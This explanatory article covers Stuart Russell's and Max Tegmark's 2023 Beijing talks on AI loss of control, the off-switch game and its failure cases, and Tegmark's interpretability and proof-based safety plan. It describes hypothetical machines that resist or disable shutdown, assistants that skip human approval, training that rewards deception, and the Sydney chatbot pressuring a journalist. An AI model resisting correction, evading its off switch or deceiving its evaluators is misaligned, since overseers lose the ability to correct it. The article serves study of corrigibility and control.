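# Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark at the 2023 BAAI Conference in Beijing

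## The conference, the two speakers and what is on record

In June 2023 the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark spoke at a conference in Beijing about the danger that people could lose control of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Russell teaches at the University of California, Berkeley, and Tegmark at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and each has a technical proposal for preventing this. Russell wants machines that are never certain what people want, and so have a reason to ask, to defer and to let people switch them off. Tegmark wants to find out how a trained neural network (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) computes its answers, and then move what it has learned into software that comes with a mathematical proof that it is safe. Both men had backed the pause letter, an open letter published that March that asked for a six-month halt in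 training the most powerful systems.

### The host and the event

Their host, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), is a non-profit research institute. According to Longport's preview of the event, *2023 Beijing Intelligence Conference* (2023), a group of universities and companies, including Tsinghua University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Baidu, Xiaomi and ByteDance, created it in November 2018 with backing from the Ministry of Science and Technology and the city of Beijing. *Top scientists call for closer global cooperation in countering AI risks* (2023), a report in the state-run newspaper Global Times, describes the institute as "private", which seems inconsistent with the government's role in its founding.

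BAAI also builds large AI models. At the 2023 conference, where Russell and Tegmark warned about the race to build ever larger systems, it released a new generation of its models, WuDao 3.0, as open source. The release included language models with 7 billion and 33 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

The institute has held its conference every year since 2019. China Policy's *Beijing Academy of AI annual conference* (2023) notes that its line-ups have earned it the nickname "AI Spring Festival Gala", after China's new year television show. The 2022 conference ran for three days entirely online, with more than 200 experts, according to Beijing Foreign Affairs Office's *2022 BAAI Conference Kicks Off* (2022). China Policy also lists more than 200 scholars and practitioners for 2023, some of them online. That figure probably includes only the invited experts, not the audience.

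Synced's *Forefront Dialogues With AI Luminaries Sam Altman, Yann LeCun, and Geoffrey Hinton* (2023), a report from after the event, and Longport's preview both date the conference to 9 and 10 June. China Policy gives 9 to 11 June, but no account places a session on the 11th, so the two-day version is almost certainly right.

### Two speakers, two sessions

Russell and Tegmark spoke on different days and in different parts of the programme, though press reports that list the Western guests together make it seem that they addressed the same session.

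Tegmark spoke in the main programme on Friday 9 June. Right after Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, gave a lecture by video link, the moderator brought Tegmark on stage as the "next keynote speaker". The evidence is the live English captions at the bottom of PingWest's *图灵奖得主杨立昆在北京智源大会上分享对人工智能未来的看法* (2023), a Chinese news item about LeCun's lecture. Tegmark's talk was titled "Keep AI under control". He opened in Chinese, switched to English, and afterwards took questions from Zhang Yaqin, a Tsinghua professor and former president of Baidu. During the talk he told the audience that Russell would cover other aspects of the problem. Global Times also dates the talk to Friday, but its reporter wrote that Tegmark "told the forum", which may have added to the confusion.

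The AI Safety and Alignment Forum ran all day on Saturday 10 June. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, opened it by video, and Geoffrey Hinton, the deep-learning pioneer who had recently left Google, closed it. Hinton was scheduled to start at 4.40 pm, according to Longport's preview. Russell spoke between them, in a dialogue with Andrew Yao (Yao Qizhi), a Tsinghua computer scientist and winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. The preview also lists Christopher Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, and the writer Brian Christian, an affiliate of Russell's research centre, but not Tegmark.

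It is less clear whether Russell also gave a lecture of his own that day. The preview mentions only the dialogue, and the one detailed news report describes him as speaking "at the meeting" without specifying whether he did so in a lecture or in the dialogue. He had at least planned to be in Beijing from 8 to 10 June for meetings with senior academics and government officials, according to *CHAI Progress Report May 2022* (Russell, 2023).

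### Russell and Tegmark

Russell and Peter Norvig wrote the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which the biography in the World Economic Forum's *Stuart Russell* describes as widely used in the field. In *Human Compatible*, his 2019 book for general readers, Russell argues that the field has been building machines on the wrong plan. At Berkeley he founded the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI), whose stated objective is to turn AI research towards "provably beneficial systems". In the progress report, Russell and his staff explain that "provably" means a system's builders must be able to prove that it will work in both expected and unexpected situations, not just that it seems to work.

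Tegmark came to AI from cosmology. His research at MIT now combines physics, neuroscience and AI, and he told the Beijing audience that his group had worked for about seven years on understanding the insides of neural networks. He is best known to the public for *Life 3.0* (2017). Tsinghua AIR's *Max Tegmark & Professor David Krueger Discuss the Impact and Risks* (2023) summarises the title as referring to a coming stage of life that can redesign its own hardware as well as what it has learned. He also co-founded and is president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce catastrophic risks and published the pause letter. His abstract for a September 2026 talk, *Neural network interpretability* (Tegmark, 2026), still describes his programme of getting networks to export what they have learned into formally verified code.

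### The spring of 2023

OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the much stronger GPT-4 in March 2023. In April, the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules for similar services. The draft mattered directly to BAAI, the conference's host, which advertised its new language models as compliant with China's data requirements. China Policy's analysts doubted this because the training data included ordinary internet sources such as Wikipedia.

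Then, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority on the level of pandemics and nuclear war. In *AGI Safety*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker names five of the signatories: Hinton, his fellow Turing laureate Yoshua Bengio, and the heads of three leading AI companies, Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Tegmark also signed, as did Zhang Yaqin, who questioned him on stage in Beijing ten days later.

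The statement is good evidence that the people building the systems had become concerned. It gives little support to any particular account of the danger, because its single sentence includes no mechanism, probability or remedy, and people who disagreed about all three could sign it. Russell and Tegmark were offering a mechanism, a probability and a remedy.

### AGI, alignment and loss of control

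Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual tasks. In Beijing, Tegmark explained the idea with a picture of a landscape, where the height of each point shows how hard a task is for a machine and the sea level shows what machines can already do. He said the water had risen a long way in three years, over programming and some kinds of art. AGI is reached when all the land is under water. One of the peaks is AI research itself, and once machines can do that work, they might produce their own successors in a week or a day where people need a year. Such a process would end in superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person.

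Alignment means making an AI system pursue what people want it to pursue. This definition doesn't specify which people. Tegmark described the technical problem as making an individual AI do what its *owner* wants. He gave LeCun's computer, which had failed in the middle of LeCun's lecture, as an example of a machine "not so aligned". By Tegmark's definition, a terrorist's obedient machine would count as aligned. He accepted that consequence and treated the conduct of owners as a separate problem for policy to address.

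Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or steer AI systems. Russell has described his research of the past decade as an answer to this problem. In testimony to the US Senate in July 2023, he asked how humans can "maintain power, forever, over entities" that will eventually become more powerful than they are (Russell, 2023, *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*).

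In Beijing, Tegmark illustrated the idea with the woolly mammoth and Russell with the gorilla. The mammoth is extinct, while gorillas survive but have lost control, because what becomes of them depends on human decisions. Neither comparison shows how likely the outcome is. Engineers have some say in what they build, whereas people did not design themselves to serve gorillas.

An AI system can also be aligned or controllable without being both. If a system is badly aligned but people can still switch it off, they can repair it. A well-aligned system that nobody can switch off might do no harm for years, but nobody could correct its aims if they turned out to be slightly wrong or drifted. Russell tries to achieve control through alignment, by giving the machine a reason to accept correction. Tegmark would have people refuse to run any powerful system that comes without a proof.

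### What survives of the talks

Tegmark's appearance is much better documented than Russell's. The PingWest captions provide a nearly full text of his lecture and the questions after it, with a notice that they are a rough draft and may not be verbatim. They contain errors, such as "Sassabis" for Hassabis and "zip line" for Zipf's law, a regularity in how often words occur. They also break off in several places where the screen froze. One gap omits the name of whoever wrote a paper on beating a champion-level Go program, very probably the paper Russell co-wrote with colleagues at CHAI and elsewhere. The captions are reliable enough for the order of Tegmark's argument and the substance of his examples, but his exact wording needs checking against another source.

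Global Times quoted a few sentences of Tegmark's lecture, which can be compared with the captions. The quotations on China's growing influence match the captions almost word for word, although the reporter may have worked from the same captions. The endings differ. In the captions, Tegmark hopes for "a wonderful future with AI by keeping it under control". Global Times ended the quotation after "AI" and completed the sentence in the reporter's own words, attributing the wonderful future to a continued focus on developing the technology. The newspaper therefore left out the condition that AI be kept under control, which was central to the lecture.

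Russell's remarks are much less well recorded. Global Times did not mention him, and much of the other coverage went to Altman; Li's *OpenAI CEO*, for instance, relayed a Bloomberg report of Altman's speech. The main account of what Russell said is Wallstreetcn's *"Turing Award winner" Yao Qizhi talks with Stuart Russell* (2023), a short Chinese news story that circulates in a machine translation. Russell probably spoke in English, in which case his words have been translated into Chinese and back. At least one passage is garbled. It has him complaining that the study of large language models is not yet a proper science, since nobody can connect what the models do with what happens inside them, and then concluding that AI is therefore "a deeper science". The story can be used for the gist of his remarks, but not for his exact wording.

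Synced adds three sentences on Russell's views, reporting that AI could greatly raise the quality of life or destroy civilisation, that companies should rethink their strategies, and that governments should regulate. None of this is quoted or specific to Beijing. Russell had been making the same case to journalists since the spring, and CHAI's list of his press appearances includes an April article in Berkeley News about his call for a new approach to a "civilization-ending" technology. Synced is therefore weak evidence for what he told the forum on 10 June. Longport's preview announced a live stream of the forum, so footage once existed, but neither a BAAI recording nor a Chinese transcript of Russell's session is easy to find today.

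Evidence about the two men's case falls under three labels. "At the conference" covers only what the captions or press reports record from 9 and 10 June. "Elsewhere in those weeks" covers Tegmark's discussion with the Cambridge researcher David Krueger at Tsinghua on 8 June, his debate with LeCun in Toronto on 22 June, Russell's interviews that spring, and Russell's Senate testimony of 25 July. "Published work" means their books and papers, whatever the date. Tegmark presented his plan to have machines prove their own safety in his conference lecture, and he had presented a version of it at Tsinghua the day before. Russell's design for machines that are unsure what people want appears in neither surviving account of his remarks at the forum, so its details have to come from his published work.

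## Russell's case for machines that are unsure what people want

At the AI Safety and Alignment Forum on 10 June 2023, Russell said that nobody had yet built AGI. According to Wallstreetcn, he called large language models one piece of a puzzle whose finished picture is still unknown. ChatGPT and GPT-4 do not "answer" questions, he said, because they do not understand the world. He added that aircraft engineers can show how a plane's shape and engines keep it in the air, while people who build language models can show nothing similar. He made his gorilla comparison after a complaint about competition between technology companies.

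In his Senate testimony six weeks later, Russell explained the remark about answering. He said there was evidence, which he admitted was anecdotal, that ChatGPT does not consult a coherent internal model of the world before it replies. For instance, it made up medical references, and in one exchange its answers were first that an elephant is bigger than a cat and then that neither is bigger. He also said the models had no memory beyond the text in front of them, could not deliberate for long before producing output, had difficulty with complex plans and could not add long numbers correctly. He doubted that more data and computing power alone would lead to AGI.

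Much of that list is now out of date. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, Live Science reported in "Why would you ruin your career?" (September 2026). In "Rewriting Bun in Rust" (July 2026), the engineer Jarred Sumner describes how Anthropic's Claude, supervised by one engineer, moved a program of about 535,000 lines into another programming language in 11 days. Work like this takes long deliberation and planning. Russell was still making the point in February 2025, when he told an Oxford audience that transformers, the type of network behind these models, cannot sit and think about a hard question, according to Cheng's *Write-up of the Ethics in AI Colloquium*. By then OpenAI had spent several months selling a model trained to reason at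 length before replying.

The aircraft comparison concerns how well people understand the models, so a proof in mathematics does not answer it. Russell's case for a different design becomes more pressing as machines become more capable, and it does not depend on language models being weak.

### The trouble with a fixed objective

Russell criticizes what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people build a machine that is good at achieving objectives and then give it one, such as checkmate for a chess program or a destination for a navigation app. *Safe AI*, a set of his slides from May 2023, defines a machine as intelligent to the extent that one can expect its actions to achieve its objectives (Russell, 2023).

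In chess this is harmless, because only checkmate counts. Outside games, people can rarely write down everything they care about. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, compares this problem to a genie's three wishes, where the third is always used to undo the first two. He also compares it to King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and got exactly that. He calls the standard model "a mistake" because it applies a definition of intelligence that makes sense for humans, who act on their own objectives, to machines whose objectives may differ from ours.

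A mistake in a machine's objective is more dangerous when the machine is more capable. A machine told only to stop climate change might do so by getting rid of the people who cause it. Russell (2024) gives this example in *AI*, a talk to safety researchers. Whatever its objective, such a machine would also have a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, because it can achieve very little once it is off. As Russell puts it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. The machine would have this reason even if nobody programmed it to protect itself.

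Russell's example from existing technology is the software that chooses what people see on social media. Its objective is to maximize clicks or time spent, and he told the Senate that it learns to change users so that their choices become more predictable. This claim rests on theory and simulations. Russell said researchers could not test it on a large scale because the platforms would not give them access, so it is best treated as plausible.

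Language models do not quite fit this picture, because their basic training teaches them to imitate human text rather than to achieve an objective in the world. Russell thinks this is worse, because people write to persuade, to sell or to win someone's love, and a system that imitates them well may acquire the same goals and pursue them for itself. He pointed to "Sydney", an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which spent pages urging a New York Times journalist to leave his wife. The conversation shows that a model can keep producing goal-directed text against a user's wishes, but it is weaker evidence that the model had a lasting goal of its own.

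### Assistance games

Russell's alternative is a machine that has to serve a person's preferences without knowing what they are. It learns about them from what the person does, including choices, commands, requests and decisions to leave things alone. The formal version is the assistance game, which Russell and his colleagues first called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL).

The simplest assistance game has one person and one machine, which act in the same environment and receive the same reward. The reward depends on the state of the world, both players' actions and a quantity, usually written θ, that represents the person's preferences. The person knows θ, but the machine starts with only a probability for each possible θ and revises these probabilities as it watches. Its strategy can depend on everything it has seen so far, but not directly on θ.

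A machine's uncertainty about what people want changes its behavior only if it can learn more about their preferences while it is running. It then has a reason to ask questions, to wait and to treat a correction as information about its objective. A machine that can never learn more may as well average over the possibilities and treat the average as a fixed objective.

The word "provably" in "provably beneficial AI" also comes from work on assistance games, for which Russell lists three results in the 2022 essay. A robot that solves an assistance game will on average not leave the person worse off, given certain assumptions about its initial beliefs. If it is uncertain about the person's preferences, it has no incentive to prevent the person from switching it off. It will also tend to leave alone parts of the world whose value to the person it doesn't know. These theorems apply to an idealised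 machine that solves the game correctly, and they don't establish whether a given piece of software is such a machine.

### The off switch, with numbers

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, contains the second of these results. In the game, a robot considering an action has three options. It can act at once, without asking the person. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

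Suppose the robot believes that the action is worth somewhere between −40 and +60 to the person, with every value equally likely. The paper uses a bell-shaped distribution, but the reasoning is the same. Acting at once is worth 10, the average of that range. If the robot waits and the person judges correctly, the person allows the action only when its value is positive. That happens with probability 0.6, and the average value in those cases is 30, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. The robot gains 8 by leaving the decision to the person, because the person blocks the action when its value is negative.

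But people make mistakes. Suppose the person decides wrongly with probability *e*, whatever the stakes. The good cases now contribute 18 × (1 − *e*). The person also lets through a share *e* of the bad cases, which have probability 0.4 and an average value of −20, and this subtracts 8*e*. Waiting is therefore worth 18 − 26*e*, which is more than 10 only if *e* is below 8/26, or about 0.31.

Now let the robot learn more while its best guess stays at 10.

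| Robot's belief about the action's value | Acting at once | Waiting, if the person never errs | Error rate below which waiting is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to +60 | 10 | 18 | 31% |
| −10 to +30 | 10 | 11.25 | 10% |
| 0 to +20 | 10 | 10 | none |
| Exactly 10 | 10 | 10 | none |

Once the robot is sure that the action is not harmful, it gains nothing by waiting, even if the person judges perfectly. If the person might wrongly refuse, acting at once is better. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that a robot that is certain of the person's preferences should wait only if the person is perfectly rational.

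In their model, the person errs mostly when little is at stake, rather than at a fixed rate. If the robot's belief about the action's value is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its gain from waiting is σ² × *r* − |μ| × *c*. Here *r* measures how closely the person's decisions follow the action's true value, and *c* is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. Uncertainty and good human judgement both favour waiting. Ignoring the person is sometimes right. In the paper's example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), Wängberg and colleagues extended the analysis to any belief and any pattern of human error, and found that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

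Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot is most useful when its uncertainty about what people want matches the evidence it has. Designers who make a robot more unsure than that make it more deferential but less useful. It loses more usefulness when it has more actions to choose from, as a capable system would.

### If the machine starts from wrong beliefs

All of this assumes that the programmers have described the problem correctly. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) examines what happens when they haven't. A robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. With 10% probability, a programmer has got a sign wrong, and the robot counts the −50 outcome as +54. The faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the person tells it. This causes a loss of 50 in 5% of all cases, or 2.5 averaged over all cases. Since no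 outcome is worth more than 2, the person loses overall.

Adding a shutdown command does not help, because the faulty robot has no reason to obey it. If the programmers hard-code obedience to the command, the person can gain 0.9 on average, but the problem returns if the robot can find a route where nobody can give the command. Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on something like one small module that engineers can check, rather than on every belief and value in the machine being right.

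Russell's side concedes much of this. In the 2022 essay, the guarantee of benefit depends on the robot's initial beliefs, and the off-switch paper warns that an overconfident robot "will be difficult to correct". Russell also asked the Senate to require a working way to terminate any AI system, and in the 2024 talk he wanted a built-in off switch as a backup. An uncertain machine can also have a hard-wired switch, but if it needs one, its uncertainty alone has not solved the control problem.

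### If the machine has learned enough

The last rows of the table contain another objection, which critics call the problem of fully updated deference. A machine that defers because it is uncertain will stop deferring once it has learned what it needs. One reply is that a machine that knows what people want no longer needs an off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do not go quite that far, since a person may still know a fact about the world that the machine doesn't. The harder case is a machine that is certain but wrong, which may look from the outside just like one that is right.

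"The Off-Switch Game" also acknowledges that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information in its model. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs elsewhere and then decide for itself.

Russell's list of open problems gives some reason to think that the uncertainty would last. People's preferences change, and it is unclear whether a machine should serve the preferences a person had in 2022 or the ones they have in 2035. Behaviour is also a poor guide to preferences. A machine that assumed people were perfectly rational would conclude that the loser of a chess game had wanted to lose. But these difficulties can also cause harm. A machine may find it easier to change people's preferences than to satisfy them, and one that misreads behaviour can become confident in a wrong conclusion about what people want.

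Watching a person more carefully does not always reveal their goal either. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that when an action is the best choice under two different goals, a machine that treats it as ordinary behaviour cannot become certain of the true goal from seeing it, however rational the person is. For example, someone filling a kettle may want tea or coffee. The paper proposes that the person choose actions that reveal the goal and that the machine interpret them with that in mind, which requires more of the person than the standard model does.

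### If the machine knows things the person does not

The original off-switch game assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows, which is a poor assumption for very capable machines. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), which Russell co-authored, drops this assumption.

In their main example a person wants an assistant program to delete some files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. Only the assistant knows whether the code it has obtained is of an older or a newer type. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

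| | Older code | Newer code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person does best to say yes on version 2.0 and no on version 1.0, for an average result of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The two do better if the assistant runs older code without asking and asks only about newer code, which raises the average to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. So the best assistant skips human approval half the time, even though it shares the person's goal exactly and the person makes no mistakes. An assistant that knows everything the person knows never needs to ask.

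The obvious remedies can make the problem worse. Garber and colleagues give examples in which the assistant asks less often after the person receives more information, or after the assistant gains a limited way to send messages. If the assistant can pass on everything it has observed, at least one best strategy again has it always defer. This condition is hard to meet for a system that takes in far more than a person can read.

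Even if an assistant skips approval only when the model shows this serves the person better, Garber and colleagues see a reason for concern, because the model's payoff may leave out part of what the person wants. This is a fair answer, but it brings back the problem that assistance games were supposed to remove, an objective that fails to capture everything people care about. Garber and colleagues also leave open how often cases like their examples arise in practice.

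### Assistance games at scale

For years researchers could solve only toy versions, usually with around ten possible goals or fewer. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), again including Russell, moved to a game with more than 10^400 possible goals. A person builds a house with an assistant's help in a version of the block-building game Minecraft, on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks. Only the person can see the plan of the house. Both gain a point whenever either places or removes a block correctly, and both lose one for a mistake.

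A standard learning method, PPO, failed. Early in training most of the assistant's guesses were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding it only for its own blocks made it slightly more active, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this "could be dangerous", because the assistant might then benefit from preventing the person from building. In their own method, a neural network predicts the hidden plan and the person's next moves. A separate search procedure, adapted from AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go, uses those predictions to choose the assistant's actions.

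They trained and tested the assistant with a simulated builder based on recordings of five people. Working alone, the simulated builder needed about 245 block actions. It needed 241 with an assistant fine-tuned to imitate a human expert, and 179 with AssistanceZero, which built about a quarter of the house. Real participants also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. The participants rated its helpfulness at 3.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. When a participant removed one or two misplaced blocks, AssistanceZero often removed the rest.

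The experiment is good evidence that the approach can work with a very large number of goals, but much weaker evidence about control. It tested how helpful the assistant was, but not whether it would accept being switched off when it had something to lose. Each goal was also a house with an exact plan, so there was always a correct answer.

In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) studied a person and an assistant who play the same game many times while the person's preferences may change from round to round. Their algorithms guarantee that the pair's average reward approaches at least 63% of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher share, unless two classes of problems that computer scientists believe to be different are the same.

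The guarantee holds only if the person also follows a prescribed algorithm, which real people will not do. The computing time also grows with the number of possible preferences, so the algorithms could not handle the 10^400 houses in Minecraft. For now, the proofs do not cover the assistance game that works at scale.

### The distance from language models

Developers train chatbots differently, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). After a model has learned to imitate text, people rank its replies, and the model learns to produce replies that rank highly. Laidlaw and colleagues object that this rewards whatever looks good to the person judging, including successful deception, and gives the model little reason to ask what a user meant. Russell regards RLHF as a special case of an assistance game, but he told the Senate that the technology of assistance games was "far from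 sufficiently well developed" for regulators to require it. In the 2024 talk, he said that nobody could yet tell people to throw away ChatGPT and buy an assistance-game system instead.

Laidlaw and colleagues sketch a way to close the gap. Messages would count as moves in the game, and the hidden goal would be a written description of a task. One language model would play the user, and another, which can see the description, would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. The assistant would then earn nothing by fooling the simulated user. But it would still be learning to satisfy a judge, and any blind spot in the judge would become part of the assistant's objective.

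Others have started with smaller parts of the problem. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) adapts assistance games to a language-model agent that must decide whether to ask a user for clarification. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) presents a coding assistant that doesn't guess the user's goal. It writes the predictable parts of a program and leaves the real choices to the programmer. This is still close to Russell's view, since he predicts in his 2022 essay that a machine that knows nothing about a person's preferences will still act to widen the person's options.

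None of this work deals with goals that a model may already have picked up by imitating people. In the 2024 talk, Russell offered assistance games as a way to avoid "at least the first problem", badly specified objectives. Adding a layer of uncertainty to a model with unknown goals would not give it the design that the theorems describe. Russell would prefer to build systems from parts that engineers understand, so he does not expect to make today's language models safe after they have been built.

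## Tegmark's plan to understand neural networks and prove them safe

On 9 June 2023 Tegmark told the BAAI Conference that people can learn how neural networks work, even though nobody designs what happens inside them. According to Synced, he argued for mechanistic interpretability, which means working out how a network computes its outputs from its weights and activations. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and the activations are the values of its artificial neurons as it runs. Tegmark compared the field with neuroscience. Neuroscientists can record only a limited number of neurons at a time, and ethical rules restrict the experiments they can do. Someone with a copy of a neural network can measure every neuron and weight, change any of them and run the network again.

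Tegmark said this young field was already moving much faster than traditional neuroscience. He hoped that with more researchers it could go beyond judging whether to trust a system and produce one guaranteed to be trustworthy. Three months later, in *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) added the intermediate goal of using what researchers learn to make a system more trustworthy.

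Complete access is an advantage, but a company can print out every weight of its model and still not know why the model gave a particular answer. The last goal is also much harder than the first, because a guarantee has to cover everything the system might do, while finding one hidden flaw is enough to show that a system doesn't deserve trust.

The day before the lecture, Tegmark and David Krueger had discussed the risks of AI at Tsinghua University. Tsinghua AIR's summary lists three. The first is that nobody understands in depth why AI systems succeed. The second is that the systems may therefore behave in unexpected ways, which is tolerable in a chatbot but could be catastrophic in a system that controls nuclear weapons, biotechnology or military operations. The third is that safety research is falling behind, partly because companies that want to maximise profit control AI development.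 Tegmark suggested using AI to explain AI and to help prove that it is safe. According to the summary, people could fully control AI once they had a theory that explained its behaviour. That doesn't follow, because a good explanation might show that a system is dangerous, and a company under commercial pressure might run it anyway.

Tegmark gave a similar talk, "Keeping AI under control through mechanistic interpretability", at MIT on 21 July. The programme for MIT's *The impact of chatGPT and other large language models on physics research* (2023) lists it as a 15-minute talk, after a keynote by LeCun the same morning.

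Tegmark's plan has four steps. Engineers first train a neural network to do a task. Researchers, or another AI, then work out the method the network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code. In the last step, called formal verification, they prove that the code meets a specification, an exact statement of what it must do. People then run the code instead of the network.

### Addition on a circle

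Research by Tegmark's group on addition modulo 59 is an example of working out a network's method. Modular addition works like a clock, where three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. Modulo 59, the count returns to 0 after 58, so 40 + 30 gives 11. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to do these sums and looked at how the networks represented the numbers.

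The numbers had usually formed circles. In the simplest arrangement, each number is 360/59 degrees, or about 6.1°, further around the circle than the one before. This puts 40 at 244.1° and 30 at 183.1°. Adding these angles and subtracting 360° gives about 67.1°, the position of 11. The circles in the trained networks were less tidy. In one, each number was 17 places after the one before, but adding angles works just as well there.

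A network has no protractor, so it stores each point as the cosine and sine of its angle. It can then use a rule from school trigonometry:

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

The network scores each possible answer, giving the highest score to the one whose angle matches the sum. Zhong and colleagues call this method the Clock.

The Clock requires the network to multiply its inputs. Networks with a fixed attention mechanism, which makes multiplying harder, used another method, which Zhong and colleagues call the Pizza. These networks took the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. For 40 and 30, the midpoint lies in the direction 213.6°, and doubling this gives 427.1°, or 67.1° after subtracting a full turn. The method works badly when the two numbers are nearly opposite each other, because the direction of a midpoint close to the centre is hard to read. The networks compensated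 by using several circles at once. When the researchers left one network with a single circle, it got 32.8% of the sums right, compared with 91.4% with three.

This explains how a network can generalise, or give correct answers to questions it never saw in training. A circle works for every pair of numbers, including pairs the network hasn't seen. There are only 3,481 ordered pairs to add, so a network could instead memorise the answers it is shown, but that wouldn't help with new pairs. In the abstract of his September 2026 talk, Tegmark writes that such geometric structure emerges because it helps with generalisation. Someone who has found the circle has a reason, beyond the network's good test score, to expect correct answers to new sums.

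For addition modulo 59, researchers know every correct answer in advance and could check all 3,481 sums without understanding the network. But nobody could test a language model on every possible text, and most questions people ask it have no single correct reply.

Even the toy task was complicated, because similar networks learned different methods. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) found that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of a single, more abstract method. Each group of neurons favours a set of roughly evenly spaced answers, and together the groups pick out the right one. This is good news for Tegmark, because researchers may not need a new explanation for every network. But the result came two years after the first paper and still covered only modular addition.

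### From a network to a program

At the New Orleans Alignment Workshop in December 2023, Tegmark showed all four steps for the addition of binary numbers, which he called a toy example (Tegmark, 2023, *Provably Safe AI*). *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024), a paper from his group, explains how it works.

They trained a recurrent network, which reads the two numbers digit by digit and keeps a running internal state. When they plotted about 10,000 of these states, they found four tight clusters. The clusters encoded two bits, the digit to write down and the digit to carry. The software then listed how the network moved from one cluster to another and searched for the shortest formulas that gave the same results. It produced a few lines of Python that add and carry as children learn to do at school. The researchers used Dafny, a language for verified programming,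 to prove that the program correctly adds any two binary numbers.

They tried the automatic part of the method on 62 tasks and obtained a fully correct program for 32. GPT-4 Turbo, which they asked to write programs from examples, solved 30. The new method solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo missed, and neither solved 19. The new method failed at adding in base 3, checking whether parentheses were balanced and tracking the smallest number so far in a list. Sometimes the network's internal states were too noisy to sort into exact values. Other times it stored information as continuous quantities, while the method looks for whole numbers or bits.

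The group had discarded any task that its networks couldn't learn perfectly, so 32 out of 62 measures only how often it could turn a successful network into code. People also had to set up the proof in Dafny. Still, the experiment shows that software can sometimes turn a trained network into a readable program without anyone studying the network. But any programmer could write a binary adder, and the experiment doesn't show that the method works for skills that people can't already program, where the plan would be most valuable.

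### Provably safe systems

Tegmark and Omohundro extend the plan to the machines that run the code. Powerful AI would consist of proof-carrying code, software that comes with a proof that it meets its specification, and chips would run nothing else. Secure hardware would also control drones, laboratories and other dangerous equipment, checking each action against formal rules before allowing it. A terrorist group trying to make and spread a virus, for example, would have to get past checks on the AI that designs the virus, the chips that run the AI, the machine that makes the DNA and the drones that release the virus.

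People would write the specification. An AI could write the code and the proof, but not the program that checks the proof. This division makes sense because a proof is much easier to check than to find. A checker for Metamath, a formal language for mathematics, takes about 300 lines of Python, which is short enough for people to inspect. The search for a proof grows exponentially with the proof's length. Finding a proof of 40 binary symbols could mean searching about a trillion strings, but only about two million if the problem can be split into two halves of 20 symbols each. Tegmark and Omohundro expect language models to be good at finding such splits.

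The scheme doesn't depend on the AI's motives, because a proof checker rejects a false proof whoever wrote it. As Tegmark says in *Max Tegmark*, a short profile from the Future of Life Institute, "no matter how smart it is, it can't do the impossible". The off-switch game, by contrast, relies on the machine having a reason to defer.

He and Omohundro also argue that theirs is the only path to controllable AGI. They start from a theorem by Kurt Gödel, which says that a statement has a proof if it is true in every situation the axioms allow. Computers have a finite number of states, so if no proof of safety exists, they reason, there must be some way to make the system unsafe, and a superintelligent adversary may find it. This is right for a finite, fully described machine, because checking all its states would itself be a proof. But that proof could be far too long for anyone to find or store.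 A system may therefore be safe although nobody can prove it, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that people will find proofs for the systems they most want to use.

### Larger networks

Tegmark and Omohundro agree with their critics that large neural networks are too messy to verify directly. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a maintainer of the software-testing library Hypothesis objects that even a model with a few billion parameters is far too big for verification tools. This is a good objection to proving things about the network itself, but Tegmark wants to replace the network, so his plan depends on whether anyone can extract what the network has learned.

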